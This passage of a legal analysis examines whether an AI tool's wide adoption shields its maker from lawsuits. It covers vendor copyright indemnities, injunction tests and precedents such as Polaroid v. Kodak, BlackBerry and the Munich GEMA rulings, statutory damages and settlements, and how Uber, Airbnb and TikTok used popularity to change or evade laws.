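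Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reported that the judge in the Lyons case decided only that the state case might not resolve everything. He did not consider whether OpenAI was at fault.

### Vendors' promises to pay customers' legal costs

Businesses that wanted to use generative AI in 2023 faced a different risk: the output might copy someone's work and get them sued. Microsoft addressed this that September by announcing its Copilot Copyright Commitment. If a third party sues a business customer for copyright infringement over its use of Copilot or the output, Microsoft will defend the customer and pay any settlement or judgment. Adobe had already offered this kind of promise, called an indemnity, for its image generator, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic followed with their own.

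Microsoft attached conditions when it made the offer:

- The promise covers paying business customers and not people using free consumer versions.
- The customer must have kept the product's content filters and other safeguards switched on.
- The customer must not have tried to produce infringing material, and must have the right to use whatever it put into the tool.
- Trademark claims over the customer's use of the output in its own business, for example as a logo, are excluded.

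At the time, GitHub's terms for its coding assistant, Copilot, also excluded suggested code that the customer had changed. Programmers often change suggested code, so this exclusion could matter a lot.

Suppose a marketing agency uses Copilot to write a brochure, and a travel writer sues because two paragraphs match her guidebook. If the agency left the filters on and only asked for a description of Lisbon, Microsoft should pay. If an employee pasted in the guidebook and asked for something very close to it, the agency would probably have to pay. The travel writer can sue in both cases, and her claim is equally strong.

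Indemnities let customers adopt a tool before courts have settled who is liable. They are probably cheap for the vendor if verbatim copying is as rare as the search of ChatGPT's logs suggested. They would be worth little if the vendor went bankrupt, so a start-up's promise is much weaker than Microsoft's.

AI vendors' copyright promises also don't cover injuries. If a clinic used Copilot to write advice for patients and gave one of them a dangerous dose, it could not make Microsoft pay under the copyright promise. The clinic would have to defend its own care in court, and evidence that other clinics did the same would help only if the practice was reasonable or the state still judges medical care by custom.

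## What a court can order against a tool that millions use

The number of people who use an AI tool matters most after its maker has lost in court. A US judge must consider the public interest before granting an injunction, so it is reasonable to predict that no judge there will shut down ChatGPT, whatever the judge thinks of OpenAI's conduct. That may be all someone means by calling the lawsuits moot. But judges can order many things short of a shutdown, and a company that avoids an injunction may still owe a great deal of money.

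### The test for an injunction

The modern American test comes from a patent case, *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). MercExchange owned a patent on a way of running an online market, and a jury found that eBay had infringed it. The trial judge refused an injunction, partly because MercExchange was willing to license its patents and did not use them itself. The appeals court reversed, applying its general rule that a patent owner who wins gets an injunction unless something exceptional stands in the way. The Supreme Court rejected both approaches and told judges to decide case by case. An owner who wants a permanent injunction must show four things:

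- it has suffered an injury that nobody can repair afterwards
- money would not make up for that injury
- the balance of hardship between the two sides justifies an order
- an order would not harm the public interest

The justices added that they had long handled copyright the same way, so an author who proves infringement has no automatic right to an injunction.

A tool's popularity helps its maker when a court weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest, because a shutdown costs a large company more and takes something useful away from people who did nothing wrong. But popularity can also help the copyright owner show irreparable harm that money wouldn't adequately compensate. If a chatbot has drawn readers away from a newspaper for years, nobody can say exactly how many subscribers the paper lost, so money may be a poor substitute for an order to stop.

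All the justices who took part agreed on the test, but they expected different results from it. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that courts had granted injunctions in the vast majority of successful patent cases since the early 19th century, because money does little for an owner who wants to refuse permission. Justice Anthony Kennedy worried more about firms that own patents only to collect fees. If the patent covers a small component, such a firm can use the threat of an injunction to demand far more than the component is worth. A novelist suing over AI training looks a little like Kennedy's example, since one book is a tiny part of a training set. The New York Times looks less like it, because it sells journalism and says ChatGPT competes with it.

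The New York Times was on the other side of this argument when freelance writers sued it and other publishers for putting their articles into electronic databases without permission. The publishers warned that losing would leave holes in the historical record. In *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled for the writers but said that an injunction need not follow, since the parties could agree on payment. The Times then began removing freelance articles from the databases, though no judge had ordered it to, and researchers lost access to some of them. Publishers later agreed to pay writers up to $18 million. Even without an injunction, a company can decide that changing its product is cheaper than paying for the material in it.

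### Orders short of a shutdown

Judges and settling parties have used several remedies that leave a product on the market.

| Remedy | What the company does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower order | removes a feature or particular works | Microsoft took one feature out of Word |
| Output filter | blocks answers that reproduce protected text | Anthropic agreed to keep its filters for song lyrics |
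| Time to comply | stops by a later date | Qualcomm could supply existing customers with infringing phone chips for a limited time |
| Continuing royalty | pays for future use | Toyota paid for each hybrid car it sold |
| Destruction of copies | deletes infringing files | Anthropic agreed to delete pirated books |

The Word case is probably the best guide to how an American court would treat a very popular product after *eBay*. A small Canadian company, i4i, proved that Word's method of editing custom XML, a way of labelling the parts of a document, infringed its patent. In 2009 a Texas judge ordered Microsoft to stop selling versions of Word with the feature. The order did not apply to copies people had already bought, and the appeals court extended Microsoft's time to comply from 60 days to five months. The appeals court held that a product's commercial success and the money spent developing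 it do not protect an infringer from an injunction. Microsoft removed the feature, probably without most users noticing.

A continuing royalty gives the company the most freedom. A judge let Toyota keep selling its hybrids if it paid a patent royalty of $25 a car, and later raised the rate to $98. The judges in the Napster case had refused a similar arrangement, but Napster's whole business, unlike Toyota's, depended on the infringement.

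Destruction would be the harshest remedy. The Copyright Act lets a judge order infringing copies destroyed, and in its suit against OpenAI the Times asks for the destruction of models and training sets that contain its work. There is some precedent for deleting a model. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to delete facial-recognition models built from its users' pictures. But a court would first have to decide that a model is an infringing copy, and judges disagree about this. In November 2025 an English judge found that the image generator Stable Diffusion does not store copies of its training images, and a week later a Munich court reached nearly the opposite conclusion about ChatGPT.

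Companies also replace their models often. OpenAI retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany in April 2025, about two years after releasing it. People depend on the chatbot much more than on any one version of the model behind it, so an order to retrain would be expensive but would not necessarily end the service. This weakens the claim that a widely adopted tool is too expensive to undo.

### Kodak's instant cameras

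Polaroid sued Kodak in 1976, soon after Kodak started selling instant cameras and film. Judge Rya Zobel of the federal court in Boston found that Kodak had infringed seven Polaroid patents, and in October 1985 she barred it from the instant-photography market. The Los Angeles Times' *Kodak to Appeal Ban on Its Instant Cameras, Film* reported that the order would take effect on January 9, which gave Kodak about three months.

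Kodak did not deny that Polaroid was entitled to an injunction, but it asked Zobel to suspend the order during its appeal. According to PastPaperHero's *Polaroid Corp. v. Eastman Kodak Co., 641 F. Supp. 828 (1986)*, a student's summary of the case, Kodak offered evidence of what closing the business would cost and how it would damage the company's reputation. *The Hammer Falls Harder*, an account by a member of Polaroid's legal team, reports that Zobel called Kodak's arguments about irreparable harm "seductive" and acknowledged the hardship to the owners of 16 million Kodak instant cameras. She still refused the delay, quoting another court's remark that "public policy favors the innovator, not the copier".

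Zobel also answered the argument about Kodak's own hardship, reasoning that the harm Kodak would suffer reflected its success in instant photography. Kodak had taken a calculated risk that it was infringing Polaroid's patents, and it could not use its gains from that risk as a reason to continue. If a judge applies this reasoning to an entrepreneur who follows Schmidt's advice, the growth that the entrepreneur hoped would protect the company will count for very little in the balance of hardship.

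The appeals court also refused to suspend the order, and Kodak stopped making and selling instant products that week. Its cameras needed Kodak film, so they became useless once the remaining film ran out (Fstoppers, *The Patent War That Changed Photography Forever*). Kodak offered refunds and exchanges. In October 1990 another judge ordered it to pay Polaroid $909 million, including nearly $250 million for lost profits (Los Angeles Times, *Polaroid Wins $909 Million From Kodak*, 1990).

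Kodak's defeat shows that a court can take a popular product away from its users. But the case predates *eBay*, and Polaroid was in an unusually good position because it was losing sales to Kodak, a direct rival, and could itself supply customers who wanted an instant camera. An author who wins against an AI company can't offer the public a replacement chatbot.

### The BlackBerry settlement

Research In Motion (RIM), the Canadian maker of the BlackBerry pocket email device, had millions of customers, many of them in business and government. NTP, a small Virginia firm that owned patents on wireless email and made no products, sued RIM in 2001. A jury found in 2002 that RIM had wilfully infringed five patents, according to NTP's lawyers at Wiley Rein & Fielding (2005). In 2003 Judge James Spencer awarded damages, set a percentage royalty on US BlackBerry sales and issued an injunction, which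 he suspended while RIM appealed.

In March 2005 the companies announced a $450 million settlement, but they never completed it, and Spencer later ruled that it did not bind them. NTP asked again for an order to stop the service, and the threat of a shutdown became serious.

The Justice Department then intervened. eBrandz, a news site, reported that the department had told the court a shutdown would be devastating to government users. It asked Spencer to keep them connected under any injunction. The department also had a legal reason. A patent owner can recover only money for the federal government's use of an invention, as in the photocopying case against the medical libraries, so an order that cut off federal employees would have given NTP something the law does not allow. NTP said it would exempt government and emergency workers. But officials exchanged messages with contractors and others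 who had no exemption, and someone would have had to separate the exempt users from the rest.

Spencer seemed ready to act anyway. At a hearing in February 2006 he urged RIM to settle, and Pinsent Masons' *BlackBerry dispute settles for $612.5 million* reported that he hinted he would grant the injunction. RIM settled a week later. JURIST's *BlackBerry saved by RIM patent settlement with NTP* (2006) reported that RIM paid $612.5 million for a full release and a permanent licence, which ended the need for a ruling on an injunction. *BlackBerry reaches settlement in patent dispute* (Svensson, 2006) quoted RIM's co-chief executive James Balsillie as saying the company was "taking one for the team".

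BlackBerry users kept their service, but RIM paid $162.5 million more than it would have under the failed settlement a year earlier. The price depended on how likely both sides thought a shutdown was. Unenumerated's *BlackBerry settlement* (2006), a blog post from that weekend, argued that RIM would have paid far more if the injunction had taken effect and if the Patent Office had not begun rejecting NTP's patents. The large number of users made a judge more reluctant to order a shutdown, but it also made a shutdown more frightening for RIM.

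The Supreme Court decided *eBay* ten weeks after the settlement. NTP matched Kennedy's description of a firm that uses patents to collect fees, so under the new test RIM would still have owed damages but would have had a much better chance of avoiding an injunction.

### Song lyrics and Claude

Music publishers including Universal and Concord sued Anthropic in October 2023 over song lyrics. They asked for a preliminary injunction that would make Anthropic keep effective filters on Claude's outputs and stop using their lyrics to train future models. Anthropic agreed to keep its filters, so only the request about training remained in dispute.

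The publishers did not ask Anthropic to withdraw Claude or retrain existing models. They may have thought a judge would refuse any request that would disrupt a product people were using. Judge Eumi Lee of the federal court in northern California still denied their request in March 2025. Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims* gives two main reasons for the denial.

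The first was that the request was too vague. Judge Lee objected to the "enormous and seemingly ever-expanding scope" of the works it covered. The publishers could not tell her how many songs the request included, or how Anthropic could check whether it was complying. Anthropic had argued that leaving an unknown quantity of material out of its training data would be "virtually impossible", according to Silicon Republic's *Anthropic wins against music publishers with rejected injunction* (2025).

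The publishers had also failed to show irreparable harm. The reputational damage they described seemed to come from Claude's outputs, which the agreement already covered. They said training had reduced the fees they earned from lyrics websites, but Judge Lee did not think those sites competed with Claude. She also noted that the publishers had not shown why money could not compensate them.

Neither reason depended on how many people used Claude. According to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*, the recording industry's trade group had reminded the court that piracy services once warned of the same choice between innovation and copyright, and lost. Judge Lee did not have to weigh that argument, and she did not rule on fair use.

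The publishers have since fixed part of the problem. In March 2026 they asked Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed the lyrics to 499 named songs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), and a list that short is much easier to put into an order. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that she called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" at a hearing that autumn. If the publishers win, they could ask for a permanent injunction covering those songs, though they would still have to explain why money was not enough.

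### The Munich ruling against OpenAI

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, decided on November 11, 2025, a regional court in Munich granted an injunction against OpenAI. The case was brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, over nine German song lyrics, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". With web search switched off, GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a song were, and the answers contained recognisable parts of the lyrics. The judges concluded that GPT-4 and a later version, GPT-4o, had memorised the lyrics, and that this made the models themselves copies.

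The court ordered OpenAI to:

- stop reproducing the nine lyrics in its models
- stop reproducing them in the chatbot's answers
- tell GEMA how much it had used the lyrics and what it had earned from doing so
- compensate GEMA, in an amount to be worked out later

Each violation of the prohibitions could bring a fine of up to €250,000. ChatGPT could stay online, but a filter on its answers would satisfy only the prohibition on outputs. To comply with the prohibition on models, OpenAI would probably need a licence or a model that had not memorised the lyrics.

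OpenAI made something close to the adoption argument. It said an injunction would be disproportionate because its technology was of central importance to society and the economy and opened up possibilities in education and research. The judges left open whether German copyright law allows this objection to an injunction at all, and said it would fail in any case. They said other people's interests could count only indirectly. Other companies offered such technology, so the public could use models that did not infringe, and OpenAI could avoid the injunction by taking a licence. GEMA told the court that the AI licence it had offered since September 2024 covered music and not these lyrics, so OpenAI would have had to negotiate a separate deal.

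OpenAI also asked for six months to comply, which was how long it said training a new model would take. The judges refused because GEMA had sent a formal warning on November 6, 2024, and OpenAI could have trained a new model in the year since. Their reasoning is similar to Zobel's about calculated risk, since OpenAI had kept going after it learned of the problem.

German law sometimes lets an infringer pay money instead of obeying an injunction, but only if the infringement was neither deliberate nor careless. The judges found OpenAI at least careless. Researchers, one of whom worked for OpenAI, had shown in 2021 that its models could memorise training text.

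GEMA can enforce the prohibitions during the appeal if it deposits €200,000 as security for each, in case it later loses. OpenAI wanted a much larger deposit, based on the profits it would lose if it switched the models off for about 18 months. The judges said OpenAI could train a replacement in six months and had not properly documented the losses. OpenAI has appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and the appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

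The same Munich court went further on July 31, 2026, in GEMA's suit against Suno, which generates songs from written requests. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reported that the judges ordered Suno to stop offering in Germany a model that contained six protected works. They applied the *eBay* test because Suno had trained its model in the United States. Suno had more than a million paying subscribers. The judges used its 2.21 million visitors in one month as evidence of market harm, reasoning that the number of copies would be significant even if only one request in 176 produced a close copy. Suno can appeal too.

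These rulings are weak evidence of what an American judge would do, since German courts normally grant an injunction once they find infringement. But a company that sells the same tool everywhere has to meet the requirements of the strictest country or leave that market.

### Damages that ignore the number of users

In the United States, a copyright owner can choose between actual and statutory damages. Actual damages cover the owner's losses and any profits the infringer made from the copying, so a popular product can increase them. Statutory damages range from $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The owner gets one statutory award per work, however many people use the product.

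Anthropic's settlement with book authors shows how large these sums can become. SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) reports that it covers about 482,000 books at roughly $3,000 each and that a court approved it on July 20, 2026. Judge Alsup had found the training itself fair, so the settlement concerned only the pirated copies.

| Amount per book | Total for 482,000 books |
|---|---|
| $750 (minimum) | $361.5 million |
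| about $3,000 (settlement) | about $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 (maximum if not wilful) | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum if wilful) | $72.3 billion |

Anthropic paid about four times the statutory minimum per work, which was 2% of the maximum. A woman who was sued for sharing 24 songs owed about three times as much per song.

Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies, but the class was much smaller, partly because of duplicates and partly because an American owner generally can't claim statutory damages without registering the copyright in time. Many authors had not registered theirs, and the number of people using Claude did not affect whether they qualified.

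The number of users can affect the amount a judge or jury chooses within the range. They may consider what the infringer earned and how large an award would deter it, so a rich company may owe more per work. Suppose the two invented companies with fiction-writing assistants, one earning $1.2 million a year and the other $12 billion, had each taken these 482,000 books from a pirate library. The minimum award would be the same for both, but it would equal about 300 years of revenue for the smaller company and 11 days for the larger, so only the larger would survive it.

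The main dispute can be over how to count the works. The news publishers suing OpenAI say it took 10.8 million articles, which at $750 each would come to $8.1 billion. But the law treats the parts of a collection as one work, so OpenAI can argue that the publishers should get only one award for each day's newspaper, however many articles it contains. That would greatly reduce the total.

### Why companies settle, and what they buy

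Anthropic agreed to settle about three months before a trial over the pirated books. If it thought the chance of a $72.3 billion award was greater than about one in fifty, the settlement cost less than the expected loss from that award alone. The authors had reasons to settle too. An appeals court might have broken up the class or ruled that the downloads were fair use, and they would have waited years for the decision.

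The same arithmetic appears in other suits. Music publishers have brought a second case against Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs, and Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive* puts their claim at $3 billion. That is $150,000 a song, the most the law allows. A claim that large gives the publishers bargaining power well before a court decides whether they are right. A judge dismissed their claims in autumn 2026 but let them try again, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

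A settlement binds only the people who take part. Anthropic's settlement covers its past conduct involving the listed books and requires it to destroy the pirated files. It does not license future training or release claims over Claude's outputs. RIM's settlement was broader because the licence it bought also covered future use of the BlackBerry. Neither agreement establishes whether another company may do the same thing.

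Some AI companies buy licences without a ruling against them. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 each for a three-year licence to train on a book, half of the $5,000 a technology company would pay. That total is more per title than Anthropic paid for its past piracy. Companies may buy licences for reasons other than fear of a lawsuit, such as cleaner files or access to new material, so buying one does not prove that a company thought the law required it.

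The record companies' settlements changed the products. Universal settled with the music generator Udio in October 2025, and the two companies announced a licensed service in which songs would stay on Udio's platform. Udio immediately stopped letting subscribers download the songs they had made, then reopened downloads for 48 hours after many complained. Warner settled with Suno the next month, and Suno said it would replace its existing models with licensed ones and limit downloads. Both services stayed available on terms the record companies had helped set, and no American court had ruled on whether either company's training was lawful.

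## How a product's users can change the law or its enforcement

Politicians can protect a company that would lose in court by declining to enforce the law against it or by replacing the law with a more lenient one. A product's users can push them to do either. Some people who call the legal challenges to AI moot are predicting something like this. It has happened with other popular products, but mostly under laws that only a government enforces.

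### Companies that plan to change the law

Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry, two American law professors, gave the strategy its usual name. Pollman and Barry (2017), in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, studied companies that enter a business knowing that they will have to change the law to succeed in it. Their main example is Uber, whose app connects passengers with drivers, often in cities that limited the number of taxis. A company following this plan usually does three things:

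1. It starts operating in a legal grey area, or simply breaks the law, without asking permission.
2. It grows as fast as it can, so that it is "too big to ban" by the time regulators react.
3. When they do react, it asks its users to complain to politicians.

In 2015, Uber enlisted its New York passengers to oppose Mayor Bill de Blasio's plan to limit the company's growth. It added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which showed passengers a 25-minute wait and sent them to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan. But in 2018, after Uber had become less popular, the city stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars.

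Pollman and Barry point out that a credible promise by officials not to enforce the old statute is as good for a company's business as a new statute.

They think the strategy is likely to work when a company can add users cheaply, communicates with them often and appeals to people with both high and modest incomes. The law should be one that threatens the company with fines and not prison, and a state or local law is easier to change than a national one. It also helps if politicians decide the matter, because federal judges hold their jobs for life and have little reason to care about a petition. They attribute the failures of Napster, Grokster and Aereo to fighting national law in federal courts. Federal Express is a rare example of a company that changed national law. It began lobbying Congress to deregulate air cargo in 1976 and succeeded the next year, but only after its largest competitor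 changed sides.

A chatbot meets the business conditions about as well as any product could, because OpenAI can send a message to hundreds of millions of people, many of whom use ChatGPT at work. But copyright is a national law that private owners enforce and federal judges apply, so on Pollman and Barry's account, users will be little help to OpenAI in its lawsuit with the New York Times. They would help more if a state legislature were considering a safety rule for chatbots.

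One of the conditions has probably weakened since 2017. Pollman and Barry thought national politics was too expensive for most start-ups, because spending on the 2012 federal elections came to about $7 billion. AI companies and their investors have much more money than Uber had then. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million.

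### Uber in Miami, Austin and the Netherlands

Michael Kang, in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024), describes how Uber's customers helped it change the law in Miami. Local rules required passengers to book any car other than a taxi at least an hour ahead and to pay a high minimum fare. Uber ignored them and paid its drivers' fines. In January 2016 the chair of the county commission, a former taxi driver, proposed a bill that Uber said would drive it out. Uber emailed its customers, and the chair withdrew the bill within days. The county then legalised Uber and dropped many of its rules for taxis too.

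Kang, a law professor at Northwestern University, thinks the strategy works only if the public really likes the company. He gives the example of its failure in Austin, Texas, where most people commuted by car and relatively few relied on Uber. In May 2016 the city voted on its rules for ride-hailing companies, including fingerprint checks for drivers. Uber and its rival Lyft spent heavily and lost by 56% to 44%. Both left the city, and smaller companies that accepted the rules replaced them without much complaint from residents.

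Kang mentions only in a footnote that Uber and Lyft, after losing a public vote, got the rules they wanted from the Texas legislature, which overrode the city's. This is a problem for his argument because lobbying can sometimes succeed even when the public has voted no.

Uber had less success in the Netherlands. In July 2014 it launched UberPop, which let people without a taxi licence carry passengers in their own cars. Dutch taxi drivers needed a permit, a car with a special blue number plate and an on-board computer that recorded their trips and hours. *Institutional entrepreneurship in the platform economy* (Pelzer, Frenken and Boon, 2019) covers the next 16 months.

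Uber's Dutch director said the taxi law was unclear and out of date because it was from 2000, seven years before the iPhone. In December 2014, a court rejected the claim that the law was unclear. More than 16,000 people signed Uber's petition, but it had little effect. Uber paid its drivers' fines, as it had in Miami, but the drivers also risked a criminal record. The airline KLM and other partners stopped working with Uber as the court case approached.

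The government accepted part of Uber's argument. When it revised the law in May 2015, it dropped the requirements for taximeters and printed receipts but kept those for blue plates and computers, which ruled out UberPop. Uber launched a cheap service with licensed drivers that September and closed UberPop in November.

Pelzer and colleagues conclude that Uber could not turn its popularity with passengers into a change in the law. They interviewed officials and taxi associations, but Uber's director never gave them an interview, so they may have missed some of its lobbying. The Dutch case also differed from Miami. The law was national and fairly clear, and the taxi trade had a working relationship with the ministry that wrote it. About 80% of the trade's revenue came from contracts, such as driving patients, rather than from the street passengers Uber was after.

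After Uber lost in court, Dutch passengers could still order a cheap ride from their phones, but Uber had to use licensed drivers. Online music likewise continued after Napster lost in court, with licences from the record companies.

### Airbnb in New York

Airbnb, which lets people rent out rooms and homes to travellers, had similar early victories. In 2015, San Francisco voters rejected stricter limits on short-term rentals by ten percentage points. The company and its supporters had bought about 120 minutes of television advertising for every minute bought by the other side, and many of the ads showed hosts who needed the money to look after parents or children.

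Airbnb also organised clubs of hosts in more than 200 cities. But *Collective institutional work* (Boon, Spruit and Frenken, 2019), a study of Airbnb in Amsterdam, London and New York, argues that a platform succeeds only if it becomes both legal and legitimate, and that this depends partly on people outside the company. In New York, for example, neighbours complained about noisy visitors and about landlords who could earn more from tourists than from tenants.

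New York State banned most rentals of whole apartments for less than 30 days in 2010, but Airbnb grew there anyway. Inspectors had difficulty catching thousands of hosts one at a time. Local Law 18, which New York City began enforcing in September 2023, made their job much easier. Hosts had to register with the city, stay in the home during the visit and take no more than two guests. Airbnb and similar companies could not process payments for a host who had not registered, so the city needed to watch only a few companies.

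Airbnb sued and lost before enforcement began. Inside Airbnb, a project that collects data from the company's website, counted roughly 22,000 short-term listings in the city in August 2023 and a little over 3,000 in October. Many hosts had switched to stays of 30 days or more, which the law still allowed, so most of those homes may not have gone to ordinary tenants.

New York City eliminated most of Airbnb's business there within weeks, even though tens of thousands of visitors and hosts had been using it for more than a decade. Airbnb's popularity had delayed the law, and the company kept what it had earned in the meantime. According to Kang, the number of users stopped protecting the company once people had lived next to short-term rentals for long enough.

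Bird and Lime left rental electric scooters on city pavements without permission, and people took more than ten million rides in about a year. But many residents found the scooters a nuisance, and cities impounded them and limited their numbers without much backlash.

### TikTok

TikTok is the clearest recent case of officials declining to enforce a law against a popular product. American politicians worried that China's government could use the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to collect users' data or influence what they saw. In March 2024, as Congress considered a bill to force a sale, the app showed users a notice urging them to call their representatives. Congressional offices received large numbers of calls, but a House committee approved the bill by 50 votes to none the same day. The campaign may have hurt TikTok by showing legislators how easily a foreign-owned app could mobilise Americans.

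The law, passed that April, made it illegal to distribute or host TikTok in the United States from January 19, 2025, unless its American business was free of Chinese control. The company and some of its users argued that this violated their freedom of speech. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline, although it noted that TikTok had more than 170 million American users. The justices said that new technology with "transformative capabilities" called for caution, so they kept their reasoning narrow.

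TikTok went offline for less than a day. President Trump, who had credited the app with helping him win over young voters, then ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and repeatedly extended the order over the next year. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was already well under way.

App stores and hosting companies that carried TikTok faced a penalty of up to $5,000 for each user, or as much as $850 billion for its 170 million users. The app's popularity therefore made their legal risk much larger. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their stores for almost a month, until the attorney general assured them in writing that the government would not pursue them.

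On January 22, 2026, TikTok moved its American business into a new company. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reported that the software company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX together own 45% of it and that ByteDance kept nearly 20%. The deal valued the business at about $14 billion, roughly what analysts thought it earned from advertising in a year. The new company licenses TikTok's recommendation algorithm from ByteDance, and critics doubt that this satisfies the law, which prohibits cooperation with ByteDance over the algorithm.

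The US government treats the dispute over TikTok's ownership as settled. In July 2026 the Justice Department concluded that a separate ban on TikTok on government devices no longer applied, because "ownership" in that ban meant a controlling stake. Techdirt mocked this reasoning in *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026), pointing out that the ban names TikTok and that users never had to change apps. The White House lifted the ban in August (PYMNTS, *White House Undoes TikTok Ban on Government Devices, Citing New Ownership*, 2026). Later that month, TikTok and ByteDance agreed to pay $400 million over alleged violations of children's privacy law (Viviani, *TikTok, ByteDance reach $400 million settlement with US Justice Dept*, 2026). The ownership dispute has now moved to Europe, where Germany and Austria want European owners for TikTok's EU business (Constantin, *Germany,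 Austria want TikTok under EU ownership*, November 2026).

For a year, then, the adoption argument was right about TikTok. A law that Congress had passed and the Supreme Court had upheld had almost no effect. TikTok's users were probably part of the reason, along with the president's politics and negotiations with China. But ByteDance eventually sold most of the business at what looks like a very low price.

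Only the government could enforce the TikTok law, but the New York Times can bring its own suit against OpenAI, so a president could not protect OpenAI in the same way. Kang adds that a competitor or customer with a right to sue has no reason to care how popular a company is.

### Laws that end pending lawsuits

Congress can stop private lawsuits, however, and has sometimes ended cases already in court. This is the most direct political way to make a legal challenge pointless.

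Starting in 1998, more than 30 American cities and counties sued gun makers and dealers, arguing that careless marketing and distribution had supplied criminals with guns. In October 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most suits against gun companies over crimes that other people commit with their products and required courts to dismiss pending ones. New York City, which had sued in 2000, lost its case under the act in 2008 without a trial on whether the companies were at fault.

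The law has exceptions, including one for companies that knowingly broke a law on how guns are sold or marketed. Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School relied on that exception to sue Remington, which made the rifle used in the shooting, and Remington's insurers paid them $73 million in 2022. The exception can be hard to meet. Mexico tried to use it against Smith & Wesson and other companies, but lost unanimously in the Supreme Court in 2025.

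In the other example, telephone companies helped the National Security Agency monitor communications without warrants after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. Newspapers revealed the programme in late 2005, and customers filed more than 40 lawsuits against AT&T, Verizon and others. In July 2008 Congress required courts to dismiss such a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had been assured in writing that the president had authorised the surveillance and that it was lawful. A California judge dismissed the cases in 2009, and an appeals court upheld most of that ruling in 2011, but the customers could still sue the government.

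Popularity only partly explains these two laws. Millions of gun owners, many organised through the National Rifle Association, helped the gun makers in Congress, but the phone companies' own users were suing them. Congress protected those companies because the government had asked for their help and wanted to be able to ask again. If Congress protected AI companies in this way, the national-security argument in the Justice Department's filing for OpenAI might matter more than the number of ChatGPT users.

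Congress can change the law for pending cases, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1995 that it can't reopen a final judgment. Copyright is a form of property, so authors could argue that cancelling their claims for past copying took their property without compensation, which the Constitution forbids. Courts rejected a similar argument in the gun cases because a claim for damages is not secure property until the plaintiff has won. It is uncertain whether they would rule the same way on copyright.

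A law about music streaming is a closer precedent for AI. Spotify and its rivals had streamed many songs without paying the songwriters, often because the services did not know who owned the rights. The Music Modernization Act of 2018 created a single licence for these services. Under the Act, songwriters who sued over past streaming on or after January 1, 2018 could recover only unpaid royalties, not statutory damages, from a service that met certain conditions.

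Congress was already considering the Music Modernization Act in December 2017. On December 29, three days before the bill's cut-off date, the music publisher Wixen sued Spotify for $1.6 billion, and the two later settled. Spotify's size probably helped it, since songwriters wanted royalties from a service that so many people used, and their representatives accepted the limit on past claims in return for the new licence. Spotify escaped a large part of its liability, but it had to start paying properly, and the suits already filed went ahead.

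### What governments have proposed for AI training

No prominent US bill would do the same for AI training. The main proposals in Congress favour copyright owners, and none has become law. Within a week of the July 2025 hearing on pirated books, Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would let people sue a company for training AI on their copyrighted work or personal data without their express consent. The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners demand records showing whether a company had used their work. The CLEAR Act, from February 2026, would require companies to tell the Copyright Office which works they had used.

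The White House published recommendations for Congress in March 2026. It said it considered training on copyrighted works lawful but that Congress should let the courts decide. It was open to a law letting copyright owners bargain for payment as a group, as long as the law did not settle whether AI companies needed a licence.

The closest American proposal to the gun law is a June 2025 bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis. It would have shielded AI developers from some lawsuits over injuries when doctors, lawyers and other professionals used their tools, provided the developers published certain information about the tools. The bill would have applied only to conduct after it took effect, so it would not have ended any pending case.

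In Britain, the people who stood to lose from a proposed change to copyright law organised more effectively than AI users. British law lets researchers copy works for computer analysis without permission only if the research is non-commercial. In December 2024 the government said it preferred to allow commercial AI training too, unless the copyright owner had opted out. More than 1,000 musicians released an album of near-silent recordings in protest. Of respondents to the government's online survey, 88% wanted companies to get a licence in every case and only 3% supported the government's plan. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, so it is poor evidence of public opinion, but ministers paid attention to it. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option and would not change the law yet.

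In December 2025 a committee appointed by India's commerce ministry recommended a compulsory licence that would let AI companies train on any work they had lawful access to. The companies would pay a share of the revenue from their AI products to a central body, which would distribute it to the works' owners. The committee also wanted companies to pay for works they had already used. Nasscom, the trade group for Indian technology companies, wanted training to be free unless owners opted out.

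Under a licence like India's, a company with more users would usually pay more. At a hypothetical rate of 1% of revenue, the invented company whose writing assistant earned $12 billion a year would owe $120 million a year, and the one that earned $1.2 million would owe $12,000. The smaller company could easily afford this, whereas a fixed fee for each novel would have ruined it.

| Law or proposal | Effect on commercial training |
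|---|---|
| Japan (law, 2018) | legalises most of it |
| European Union (law, 2019) | legalises it unless the owner opts out |
| Singapore (law, 2021) | legalises it if the company has lawful access to the work |
| United Kingdom (proposal, 2024) | would have legalised it unless the owner opted out; no longer preferred |
| Hawley and Blumenthal (US bill, 2025) | would restrict it by requiring consent |
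| India (proposal, 2025) | would allow it and charge for it |
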